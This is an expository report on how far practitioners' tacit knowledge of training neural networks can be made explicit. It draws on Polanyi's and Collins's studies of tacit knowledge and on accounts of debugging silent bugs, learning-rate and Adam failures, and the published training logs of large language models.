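# How far practitioners' tacit knowledge of deep learning can be turned into scientific theory

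## Tacit knowledge, and what training a neural network involves

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks, which are programs built from simple arithmetic. A computer adjusts a network's numerical settings until its outputs are right. Language models, image generators and speech recognisers all depend on deep learning. The people who train networks have better access to what they study than almost any other experimenters. A biologist, for example, cannot inspect or control a cell nearly as completely. People who train a network can print every number inside it. They wrote the equations by which those numbers change, and they can stop the process, copy it and run it again.

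Even so, much of the work relies on judgement that practitioners cannot fully explain. An experienced practitioner may look at a plot of a network's errors, lower one setting and fix the problem, yet be able to say little more than that the curve looked wrong. Philosophers and sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for what a person uses reliably but has not stated, or cannot fully state. Some researchers expect a full theory of deep learning to replace it.

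Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, points out that engineers cannot find out how a language model works simply by looking inside it, because what it has learned is spread over many weights and a single weight rarely corresponds to a rule. (Budding also argues that the models themselves can have tacit knowledge, which is a different question from what their makers know.) Similarly, the equations of training fit on a page, but nobody can tell from reading them whether a planned training run will succeed.

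### How training works

A network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and large networks have many billions of them. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and passes every result through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The network's depth is the number of layers, and its width is the length of the lists. Training starts with random weights, so the outputs are useless at first.

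Training needs a score, called the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. The computer then works out the gradient, which is a list with one entry per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Moving every weight a little in the opposite direction should lower the loss. In symbols, with η for the learning rate, the factor that sets how far the weights move:

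new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Training depends heavily on the size of η, as a toy case shows. Suppose a network had one weight, w, and the loss were w², which is lowest at w = 0. The gradient is 2w, so each step multiplies w by (1 − 2η). With η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and gradually approaches zero. With η = 0.5, it reaches zero in a single step. With η = 1.1, it overshoots to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and grows in size without limit. It is easy to calculate that η must stay below 1 for this network, but practitioners have mostly found the limit by trial and error for networks with billions of weights, where the right step size changes as training proceeds.

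In real training, computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so the computer makes a noisy estimate from a small random sample, called the batch. The rule that turns gradients into steps is called the optimizer. The rule above is plain gradient descent. A popular alternative, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. It moves the weight by η × m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because this scales each weight's step to its own past gradients, a weight with steadily small gradients moves about as far as one with steadily large ones. Adam also needs two constants that set how quickly the averages fade. People commonly leave them at their default values, 0.9 and 0.999, and many could not explain why those values are used rather than others.

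Settings like these, which people choose before training begins, are called hyperparameters. They include the learning rate, the batch size, the network's width and depth, and the number of training steps. Ten hyperparameters with five plausible values each give nearly ten million combinations, and a single large run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so nobody tries them all, and practitioners have to guess which ones to try.

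The initial weights and the order of the batches are random, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights and somewhat different losses, so a single good result may be luck. Because a large network can memorise its examples, practitioners measure the loss both on the data it learned from (the training loss) and on data held back (the test loss). A low training loss with a high test loss means that the network has learned its examples but little that applies to new data.

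### Polanyi's claim and Collins's three kinds

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up in the slogan "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Thornton (2013) remarks in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan leaves open what kind of impossibility Polanyi meant. Perhaps people could tell any part of what they know but not all of it at once, or perhaps some of it can never be put into words.

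Polanyi's other stock example, riding a bicycle, shows the difficulty more clearly, because in this case he could state the rule. A rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt. The formula explains how a bicycle stays up, but no human can ride by following it, though a robot with quick enough reactions might.

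Since the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists acquire such abilities. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he tried to clear up the ambiguity by sorting tacit knowledge according to why it goes unsaid.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but people keep it secret or don't realize that a listener needs to be told. For example, a deep learning team might give a visitor its learning rate without mentioning that it raises the rate gradually over the first thousand steps, because everyone in the building does that. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work, as in balancing on a bicycle or touch-typing, which slows down when the typist thinks about the keys. Deep learning has no clear example of this kind, since it requires hardly any bodily skill. The closest is the perceptual skill of seeing at a glance that a loss curve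 is unhealthy, without being able to list the features that show it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working there. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but how uneven a loaf may be and still count as good bread depends on what the baker's society accepts. Deep learning has many such standards, including how large an improvement must be before colleagues take it seriously and how much effort a researcher must spend tuning the older method before a comparison counts as fair. These standards differ between subfields and change over the years, and newcomers pick them up mostly from reviews, seminars and their supervisors' reactions.

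In a 2011 reply to two reviewers in the journal of the Polanyi Society, Collins set out which kinds of tacit knowledge people can make explicit. He thought they could in principle do this for relational and somatic knowledge, but not for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". By this he meant that no series of small steps from present science leads there, though he allowed that some genius might explain the social tomorrow. He also warned against treating a whole activity as a single kind of tacit knowledge. The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to the person who has them.

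All of this is disputed. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence concerns people interacting, which does not establish that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. If so, a research community's standards are habits of its individual members, and they seem easier to write down than Collins thought. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, makes the opposite objection, that Collins concedes too much when he treats craft and bodily skill as reducible to mechanism. According to Lowney, Collins also expected that computers would never drive in traffic, because driving among other people takes social knowledge, but driverless taxis now do so every day.

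That counts against the prediction, though its effect on the classification is less clear. Collins regards building a machine for a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit. This fits a machine whose designers worked out the procedure, but it fits a neural network badly, because engineers can train one on examples to do something that none of them has described. Like Polanyi's face-recogniser, they then have a working ability but no account of it.

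Thornton's own objection is that Collins does not distinguish what a person knows from the process that the knowledge is about. On Collins's account, a typist's knowledge becomes less tacit once someone builds a typing machine, even if the typist never hears of it. Similarly, if a theorist derives the best learning rate for some class of networks, the relation between network and rate becomes explicit, but an engineer who still chooses the rate by feel knows it as tacitly as before.

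### The TEA laser

Collins's thinking on tacit knowledge began with a small field study. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed physicists who were trying to build a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. Higher gas pressure gives a more powerful beam, but a laser needs an even electric discharge, and at pressures much above a near-vacuum the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with very short pulses that crossed the gas at right angles to the beam. It had a working device early in 1968 and announced it two years later, when the secrecy was lifted. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

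In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. Later he visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried, using sources that included preprints and internal reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Often they came home from a visit, failed and went back. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

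Ordinary rivalry caused some of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that in a published article there is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered all of their visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. This seemed open but withheld a good deal, because visitors didn't know what to ask.

But the builders could not have passed on everything even if they had wanted to, because they did not know which details mattered. One had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. Another recognised, only because of his earlier experience, that a colleague's laser worked because of the inductance of a transformer, a part that everyone then thought insignificant. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, and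 a laboratory that tried to meet this standard could not do it. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The written specification was incomplete and also misleading, because it called for a precision that the laser did not need.

Collins inferred that learning to build the laser was more like learning a language than like collecting pieces of information, and that the knowledge could not be separated from the people who had it. He has since softened this view, saying in his reply in the Polanyi Society's journal that much of what the builders knew was relational, so someone could in time have written it down. Some of it may not have been knowledge at all. Early builders copied designs with a short lead at the top without knowing that the lead's inductance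 mattered, and Thornton doubts that people can be said to know something they were not even paying attention to. The same doubt applies when an engineer copies Adam's constants from someone else's configuration file and the run works, though possibly nobody in the chain of copying knows why.

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins granted that they favoured his case, because the field was so new that nobody had picked up the necessary skills as a student. He also did not claim that building from written instructions alone was impossible. By the time he wrote, one article had appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American group was working from it, though the group had begun by telephoning the article's authors.

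### The experimenter's regress

When a TEA laser worked, its beam made concrete smoke, so builder and visitor could both see at once whether the skill had been passed on. Collins next studied the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, and planned to follow the spread of know-how in the same way. He told Jomisko (2013), in *Harry's Code*, that he realised after a long round of interviews that the plan had failed. A good detector would register the waves if they were strong enough to detect, and nothing if they were not, so he had no idea what a working detector was supposed to do. He then realised that the physicists did not know what it was supposed to do either.

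This led Collins to what he named the experimenter's regress. Experiments take skill, much of it tacit, so the only reliable sign that someone has done an experiment properly is that it gives the right result. When the right result is in dispute, that sign is missing. A failure to repeat a finding may mean that the finding was false or that the person repeating it lacked the skill, and only an answer to the original question could settle which. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, argues that negative results alone did not defeat the physicist Joe Weber's early claims to have detected the waves. Certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments had been competent.

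An obvious way to resolve such a dispute is to test the apparatus on something known. Physicists calibrated detectors of Weber's type with electrostatic pulses, but Collins (1985) argues in *Changing Order* that this need not have settled anything, because Weber could have denied that such a pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Zuppone, in a doctoral thesis written against Collins, maintains that science has its own resources for ending these disputes, since what an experimental result means already depends on theory. The two positions are closer than they sound. Someone determined enough can always dispute a calibration, but the objection becomes harder to sustain the more accepted theory it requires them to reject. Collins himself thinks the situation changed in September 2015, when two far larger instruments detected a signal that no mainstream physicist now doubts. Since then, physicists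 have been able to judge a detector by what it finds.

Trust can also keep scientists trying for a while to reproduce a result after repeated failures. For about twenty years a Moscow group reported that sapphire crystals, once struck, ring for a very long time, with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies away) of up to 400 million. No Western laboratory had got past 100 million. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes watching a Glasgow team try to match the Moscow figure. The team spent a week in Moscow, hosted a Russian colleague for another week, and then worked for three weeks on a crystal he had left behind, suspending it in twenty different ways, and failed. When the Russian heard this, he checked his notebooks and reported that the crystal was not as good as he had said. Collins observes that people in telepathy research would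 take such a sequence almost as disproof. But the Glasgow physicists had seen the man work and still believed him, and in June 1999, with his help and another crystal, they got the high figure. They also had a physical reason for confidence. Nearly every mistake in this measurement drains energy from the crystal and lowers the reading, so repeated low readings were weak evidence against a high true value.

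Much of deep learning resembles the laser more than the gravitational wave detector, because success is easy to check. Anyone who trains a network to recognise speech can measure its test loss, just as anyone could see a working laser make concrete smoke. The regress appears when researchers compare methods. Suppose a team reports that its new optimizer beats Adam, and another laboratory finds no gain. The team says the laboratory chose a poor learning rate for the new method, and the laboratory says the team chose a poor one for Adam. The most natural test of whether a method was tuned well is whether it performs as well as it should, but they disagree about how well it should perform. Unlike laser physicists, the team can hand over its whole apparatus as computer files, so others can repeat the run. But they will have to tune the method again to find out whether it works on other networks.

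### Degrees of explicitness

Collins lists several ways difficult procedures become routine. Scientists visit each other and notice what nobody had thought to mention. A better understanding of the subject reveals details that people had been getting right by habit. A skill can spread through a whole community while remaining tacit, until nobody finds it remarkable, or a manufacturer can build it into equipment that anyone can switch on. People put the knowledge into words in only some of these cases. A programmer can call Adam with one line of code, but that doesn't show that anyone understands why Adam works as well as it does. Judging how far practitioners' knowledge has become science therefore requires looking at what people have been able to state, and in what form.

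Neither Polanyi nor Collins offers a scale for this, so this report uses its own working scale of three degrees.

- A **written rule** is advice in words, such as a recipe or a checklist, with no measured range of validity: "if the loss shoots up, divide the learning rate by ten".
- A **measured regularity** is a quantitative relation that experimenters have found and whose cause nobody knows, such as a scaling law, a fitted formula by which a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows.
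- A **derived result** is a relation that theorists have calculated from the equations of training and that experiments have then confirmed, such as the rule that, under Adam, the learning rate for a network's inner layers should shrink in proportion as the layers get wider.

The degrees grade statements and don't measure the skill of the people who use them. Polanyi's formula for the bicycle is a calculated relation, but children still learn to ride by practising. A written rule may save a beginner weeks of work even though nobody knows when it fails. With each higher degree, a stranger can do more with the statement alone. Someone who has only the advice to divide by ten must judge when a rise in the loss is serious enough to act on. A fitted curve gives its user a number, but the curve may bend beyond the last measurement. The assumptions of a derivation are written out, so a reader can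 check whether they hold for the network at hand before spending money on the run.

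## How practitioners find faults and tune a network

People who train networks seldom get a clear sign that something is wrong, whereas a physicist could see at once that a TEA laser did not work. A network with a fault in its code often still learns something, so the program finishes and the result is only somewhat worse than it should have been. Nobody knows in advance what loss a correct program would reach on a new task, so a disappointing loss may come from a mistake, a poor setting, or data too noisy for any network to predict better.

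### Why faults stay hidden

Programmers distinguish crash bugs, which stop a program or raise an error, from silent bugs, which give wrong outputs or gradients without any obvious symptom. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that silent bugs are hard to test for because the correct output depends on the function, the data and the context, so no general test of correctness exists.

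Training makes this worse, because a network adapts to the programmer's mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI research, gave several examples in a blog post, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). Suppose a programmer adds mirror images to a set of pictures but forgets to swap their "left" and "right" labels. The network can still do well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and reverse its answer for them. Or suppose a programmer rearranges a table of numbers wrongly and so mixes data between the examples in a batch. The network will usually still train acceptably, because it learns to ignore the data from other examples.

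*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) reported a bug of the second kind in timm, a widely used library of image models. In one model, the code attached a summary of one image to parts of another, so the model's prediction for an image depended on which other images were in its batch. The outputs shifted by up to 0.01, compared with an average size of 0.21. According to Gwardys, nobody could have detected this from the loss or the accuracy.

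*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. The system found 61 problems across five newly released language models and three training frameworks, 32 of them silent. For one model, the code left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so the model did not learn when to stop. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed an end-to-end test of training stability. Such faults often lie in code that the user did not write. *TTrace* (2025) reports three new silent bugs in the latest stable releases of NVIDIA's training libraries, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

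### A diagnosis, step by step

Karpathy recommends starting with something simple, building it up in steps, predicting what should happen at each step, and investigating whenever the prediction is wrong. He wrote these steps down as rules, and later work has measured how well some of them perform.

He begins with the loss before any training, because anyone can calculate what it should be. An untrained network that sorts photographs into ten equally common classes should give each class a probability of about 1/10, because it has not yet learned to tell them apart. The usual loss for classification is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class, which here is −ln(1/10) = ln 10, or about 2.30. With two classes it is about 0.69. In a 2024 MIT lecture on practical know-how, Phillip Isola told students to memorise both numbers, since a beginner may mistake 0.69 for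 a good result when it is no better than chance.

If the loss starts at 6, the untrained network is assigning high probability to wrong classes. Perhaps the last layer's initial weights are too large, or the inputs run from 0 to 255 when the network was designed for 0 to 1. A loss that starts far below 2.30 suggests that the code computes it wrongly, perhaps by dividing the total by too many examples. But the loss also starts low when some classes are much more common than others and the programmer has set the initial outputs to match. For instance, if one example in ten is positive, a correct two-class network set up this way starts at 0.33 instead of 0.69. Healthy models can also start high. Gwardys found that two standard image models, set up for ten classes, begin at two to six times the expected value. Even a correct starting loss proves little, because a network with randomly shuffled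 labels would also start at 2.30.

The check is more informative when someone knows what loss a particular model should have. When Wen and colleagues loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for further training, the software swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices. The matrices were square, so this raised no error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the loss of about 12.2 from guessing evenly among the model's roughly 200,000 tokens. It then fell, and the run passed the stability test, which did not depend on the loss's actual value.

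The next step is to train on a single batch of a few examples, perhaps two, until the loss is close to zero. Any reasonably large network can memorise two examples, so if the loss stays well above zero, something is wrong. The learning rate may be almost zero, or the code may break the chain of calculations that carries the gradient back to the weights. Or the programmer may have created the optimizer before replacing the network's last layer, so the optimizer still updates the old layer. Passing the test does not show that the data is correct, since a network memorises wrong labels as easily as right ones.

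Gwardys tested this check on 1,411 faulty models, made by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 working ones. Overfitting one batch exposed 24% of them. It caught 89% of the cases where the learning rate was zero, but none where the code mixed examples within a batch, because the loss can still fall in those. The 24% probably understates what Karpathy's own version would catch, because Gwardys let a model pass if its loss fell by 10% within 100 steps, while Karpathy wants a loss near zero and predictions that match the labels. The 10% test missed one real bug, in which a programmer had frozen a new output layer by mistake, but a test that required a 90% fall caught it.

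Practitioners also look at the data. Karpathy and Isola both insist on doing this immediately before the data enters the network, because any loading step after the check could still change it. Isola uses a short function that prints the data's type, shape, minimum, maximum, mean and variance. One common bug it reveals is code that clips every value at 1 when the pixels range from 0 to 255, which turns nearly the whole image into ones without stopping the program.

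Looking at the images themselves can reveal faults that no such printout would show. Isola described a network that diagnosed cancer from scans with very high accuracy, apparently by reading a letter R in the corner that indicated where the scan came from. He got the advice to look at the images from his adviser, Alyosha Efros, whose own adviser, Jitendra Malik, had told Efros to "become friends with every pixel". This advice is easy to pass on, but it takes practice to know what to notice in the pixels.

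Evidence from real bugs supports this attention to what surrounds the network. Six of the nine silent bugs that Gwardys examined from a published collection lay outside the model. In one of the six, the code shuffled inputs and labels separately. Fifteen of the 18 silent errors released with *Training with Confidence* (2025), by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, also lay outside the model.

Then comes the loss curve. Each common shape has several possible causes, and a practitioner needs a further test to separate them.

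| Shape of the curve | Possible causes | A test that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from the start | Learning rate near zero; gradient cut off; optimizer adjusting the wrong weights | List which weights change after one step |
| Falls, then flattens early | Learning rate reduced too soon; network too small; nothing more to learn from the data | Hold the learning rate constant, then enlarge the network |
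| Shoots up or turns into "not a number" | Learning rate too high; corrupt examples; too coarse a number format; faulty chip | Repeat the same steps from a saved state on another machine |
| Training loss falls while test loss rises | Memorisation; test data prepared differently | Run training examples through the test code |
| Falls suspiciously fast | Easy task; answer present in the input | Blank out parts of the input |

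The causes are hard to separate because the loss is a single average that every part of the system affects. Isola once trained simulated ants to chase each other, and the predators' reward rose a little and then levelled off. When he watched the ants, he saw that they had fallen over. From the plot alone, the task had seemed to have become too hard to learn.

People also disagree about what a good curve looks like. Isola showed his class three curves, and about a third of the students preferred one that dropped quickly and then stayed flat. He preferred a slow, steady fall, because an early plateau means either wasted computation or a problem so easy that the network learns little from it.

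When a test points to a cause, Karpathy advises changing one thing at a time and keeping the random seed fixed. Two changes made at once can cancel each other out and appear to have no effect. Amazon's engineers likewise confirm a diagnosis by rerunning the failed job with a single change. The rule works less well for tuning, because settings interact. A larger batch often needs a different learning rate, so someone who changes only the batch size may reject a good value. Testing with a single seed also doesn't show whether an improvement would hold with a different one.

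Karpathy tunes a network only once the program seems sound. He starts with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003, which he finds forgiving of poor settings, and makes the network large enough to memorise its training data. Then he accepts a higher training loss to lower the test loss. To search over several settings, he recommends trying random combinations rather than a regular grid. If the learning rate matters and a second setting doesn't, a five-by-five grid takes 25 runs but tries only five learning rates, while 25 random runs try 25.

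Both he and Isola tell of a run that was left going, over a winter break in one case and during a trip to France in the other, and gave the best results they had. The stories suggest that it can be a mistake to stop a run when its curve looks flat, although people have less reason to talk about runs whose curves stayed flat.

### When 0.999 becomes 1

One fault in Adam is small enough to follow from symptom to cause. At every step, Adam updates v, its running average of a weight's squared gradients, by

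v = β2 × (old v) + (1 − β2) × gradient²

where β2 is normally 0.999. Because v starts at zero, it is much too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing v by 1 − β2^t, where t is the number of the step. At step 1, v is 0.001 × gradient² and the correction is 0.001, so the result is gradient², as it should be.

If the computer stores β2 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory, it rounds 0.999 to 1. Bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so the two nearest to 0.999 are 0.9961 and 1, and 1 is closer. The factor 1 − β2 is then zero, so v stays at zero. The correction, 1 − 1^t, is also zero. When the computer divides v by the correction, it gets "not a number", and after one step every weight it updates is "not a number" too.

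The usual remedies would mislead anyone who did not know this. Dividing the learning rate by ten does not help, since any multiple of "not a number" is still "not a number". Lowering β2 to 0.99 works because bfloat16 stores that as 0.9883, but the practitioner might wrongly conclude that the network needs an average that fades faster. Adam's other decay constant, β1 = 0.9, is stored as 0.8984, which is harmless, so someone who checked only β1 would rule out rounding as the problem. A version of Adam without the correction would divide by the tiny constant ε alone, and the weights would jump by huge amounts, as they do when the learning rate is too high.

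Benjamin Recht and Ali Rahimi, two machine learning researchers who specialize in optimization, told a conference about a real case like this, in which a training run broke after a change in a rounding procedure. They used it as an example of how unstable gradient descent can be. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they reported that a colleague had since found the cause. The change had rounded β2 from 0.999 to 1, which led to "many divisions by zero". They now called the failure a software bug, not a flaw in the algorithm. They do not name the number format, so the bfloat16 arithmetic is only an illustration. It does show how a new rounding rule could cause this, since always rounding down would give 0.9961, which works.

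Coarse number formats can also harm training without an obvious sign. Wen and colleagues trained a model with bfloat16 weights at a learning rate of 0.000005, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not, although the loss looked normal. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Adam's step is roughly the size of the learning rate, so a weight near 0.02 is rounded back to its old value. At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.002 can change.

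### Studies of people debugging

Researchers have rarely studied how people do this work, and the samples are small. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (*iNNspector*, 2024) interviewed three model developers before designing a debugging tool. All three tracked their experiments with their own systems of file names, folders and scripts, alongside a standard plotting program. They most wanted help seeing what had changed between one model and the next. They also wanted software to catch careless mistakes, such as applying the same function twice after a layer. Some had no interest in the network's weights or the outputs of individual layers, while others had found these crucial.

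For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) have so far interviewed four academic researchers, selected from 228 survey respondents. The interviewees blamed poor or badly formatted input data for many failures, which agrees with the bug collections. Some relied more on print statements and small tests than on specialised tools, and one had written scripts that recorded each failure in a table. One complained that tutorials teach how to build a model but "none explain what might go wrong". The interviewees doubted that software could replace human intuition for the harder faults. People can report only what they can put into words, so interviews are a poor way to find out what that intuition consists of.

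Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, watched eight novices try to repair a program that predicted whether a person had a high income. Each had an hour and could use ChatGPT. The program trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is simpler than a neural network, so the results apply to neural networks only by analogy. The researchers had planted three faults: the model was free to memorise its data, the data was split without shuffling, and one class was much rarer than the other. Two participants solved all three and four solved two. The unrepaired program scored 0.16, and the best possible score was about 0.32. Participants' final scores ranged from 0 to 0.28, so some made the program worse.

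Their scores correlated with their results on a short machine learning quiz (0.93) but not with their own estimates of their experience. Four of the five best scorers directed ChatGPT with their own questions in at least half of their exchanges. Others asked what was wrong with the code and got long lists of suggestions that they could not sort through. One participant chose a sensible remedy but spent a long time on values ChatGPT proposed that did not suit the data. With eight participants, these patterns are only suggestive.

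That study used a small ChatGPT model that newer systems have far surpassed. At Amazon, a coding agent now runs the Plumbline checks, forms hypotheses and traces faults, and it located the cause of all 61 problems. A human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each finding. But the agent also had fixed rules that compared each part of training with a trusted reference, while the novices lacked the knowledge they needed to judge ChatGPT's advice.

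### Small runs and large ones

Practitioners acquire most of their judgement by guessing what a change will do and then seeing the result. Small networks make this quick. Someone whose runs take two minutes can test more than two hundred guesses in a working day, and Gwardys reports that his set of 18 checks usually takes about a second. Practitioners can also use small tests to diagnose some faults in large runs. When an eight-machine run at Amazon ran out of memory, the engineers reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes and found that it depended on the length of the texts, not the number of machines.

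Practitioners learn slowly from large training runs. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, trained for three and a half months on 384 processors. Jiang and colleagues report that its loss curve looked healthy while weights drifted apart between processors, which made the saved copies of the model invalid. The team took ten days to notice the fault and four more to diagnose and repair it. A person can work on only a few such runs a year, and the runs differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which decision affected the result.

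Some faults appear only at scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists jobs that hang, runs that drift off course, and data that faulty hardware corrupts without any error message. Wen and colleagues traced another case in which the software split a model's layers across eight processors and then summed a gradient that was already complete, so the gradients for some weights were eight times their proper value. A test on one processor could not have revealed this, because there would be no gradients from other processors to add. Adam would also hide much of the error, since its steps barely change when all of a weight's gradients grow by the same factor.

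Small networks can mislead in the other direction too. Layer normalisation, a standard operation in language models, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Isola points out that for a list of two different numbers, the result is always (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which shows only which number was larger. On a list of a thousand numbers, the operation discards almost no information. A student who tried layer normalisation in a toy network would learn to avoid something that works well in large ones.

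Amazon has found a way to partly make up for the scarcity of experience at scale. Each diagnosis ends with the check that would catch the same fault again using the fewest resources, and once a reviewer accepts the check, later models must pass it. Colleagues who never saw an expensive failure can then use what one engineer learned from it, at least where there is a trusted reference to compare with, which there isn't when choosing a learning rate for a new network.

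## What recipes, logs and code record, and what replication shows is missing

Amazon's engineers can store what they learn from a fault as an automated check. Most know-how about training takes looser forms, such as collections of advice, logs of particular runs, and published code. Replication is a good test of all of these, because an outsider who tries to repeat a result soon finds out what they leave out.

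### Collections of advice

The book *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade*, first published in 1998 and expanded in 2012, gathered advice from experienced researchers, such as shuffling the examples and bringing all inputs to a similar scale. Pedro Domingos's 2012 article collected twelve lessons from the "folk knowledge" of the wider field of machine learning.

When Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023) began Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, they could find no comprehensive guide to getting good results, only pieces of advice in blog posts, on social media and in the appendices of papers. They say this is because researchers leave out the process behind their results to tell a cleaner story, engineers in companies rarely have time to generalise from what they did, and textbook authors prefer principles even when they have practical experience.

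The Deep Learning Tuning Playbook describes a "vast gulf" between the results of experts and those of less skilled people who use superficially similar methods. If that is right, the described method is only part of what the experts use. But the Playbook adds that experts readily admit some of their practice might not be well justified, so a faithful record of what they do would include habits that make no difference. Laser builders, for example, passed on a requirement for exactly machined electrodes that turned out to be unnecessary.

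The playbook is a set of written rules, presented as opinion at the time of writing. It is limited to supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and similar problems, and it says more about where it applies than most such advice does. A robot symbol marks each point thought to need more research. It became clear how many questions nobody had studied only in the attempt to write the practice down.

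### Logs of single runs

Logs record the failed attempts that advice usually leaves out. In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 processors, and published the team's logbook. According to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, the logbook has 114 pages and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the team replaced more than 100 machines. A separate page of notes, *OPT-175B*, estimates that training ran only 52% to 59% of the time.

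The team's worst recurring symptom was a sudden rise in the loss. When this happened, the loss scale tended to fall to zero and the last layer's outputs tended to jump in size. The loss scale is a factor by which the software multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't vanish in a 16-bit number format. The team therefore went back to a copy of the model saved when the loss scale was still at least 1, lowered the learning rate and resumed training, and the run recovered. They also tried replacing Adam with plain gradient descent, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed some runs but not others.

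These interventions explain why the model's learning-rate schedule drops at several irregular points. Someone who copied the schedule without the log would be copying reactions to accidents in one run.

A log still can't show what would have happened if the team had acted differently. Google's team also saw the loss spike while training PaLM, a model three times as large. According to *HITY Protocol*, they found that the spikes seemed to occur with particular batches of data, so they stopped training and restarted from a point before the batch. A third team with the same problem can learn two remedies from these records, but not which one to use.

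The reasons for choices can also be missing. In the OPT paper, the peak learning rate falls as the models grow, from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00008 for the 66-billion-weight model. It then rises to 0.00012 for the largest model, whose rate the researchers had to keep lowering. Zhang and colleagues list these values without explaining the exception.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) combines advice with a detailed account of training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Within hours of the start, the number of tokens processed per second collapsed. The team suspected the hardware because storage reads slowed at the same times. Copying the data onto each machine's own disks fixed the large drop, but brief, sharp drops continued.

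The team then ran the job on one machine at a time and saw the same drops in speed on every machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The only remaining difference from their trial runs was the planned number of steps. When they reduced it from about 3 million to 32,000, the drops shrank. The data-loading program had been building an index that grew with the number of steps. The team replaced the program with an older one, and speed returned to normal.

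But the loss curve was now noisier. This reminded the team of a shuffling fault they had found a few years earlier, so they checked the order of the data. The replacement program read each document from beginning to end, so a single long, poor-quality file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data again, and the curve became smooth. A newcomer would have had no earlier fault to remember. The account also mistakenly swaps the headings for the short-run and long-run settings. A reader can correct this only because the text explains what the team was testing.

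The fault that wasted the most computation appeared after about a trillion tokens. The loss was falling normally, but the model scored worse on tests than its predecessor, which was little more than half its size, had at the same stage. The team had already tested every change to the design and data, so they suspected the software that split each layer's weights between two processors. They trained a smaller model with and without splitting, and the split version did worse. Both processors had used the same random seed, so the two halves of each layer started with correlated weights. The team gave each processor its own seed, confirmed that the difference had gone, and restarted training from the beginning.

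Their trial runs had contained the same fault, but the results had looked reasonable because the team had nothing to compare them with. The team discovered the fault using saved intermediate versions of the older model. Hugging Face now advises anyone comparing with an open model to ask its makers for such versions, which few papers mention.

ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists other public logs, including those for BLOOM and GLM-130B. Some projects work in the open throughout. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Marin, which began at Stanford, opens a public page for each experiment before running it, so failures stay on record.

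Collins suggested an easier remedy in his sapphire article, which the research blog Nintil quotes. Experimenters could report how hard a result was to get, for example that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new measurement now takes about seven runs. A deep learning paper could similarly report how many settings its authors tried before the one they published.

### When the code is the method

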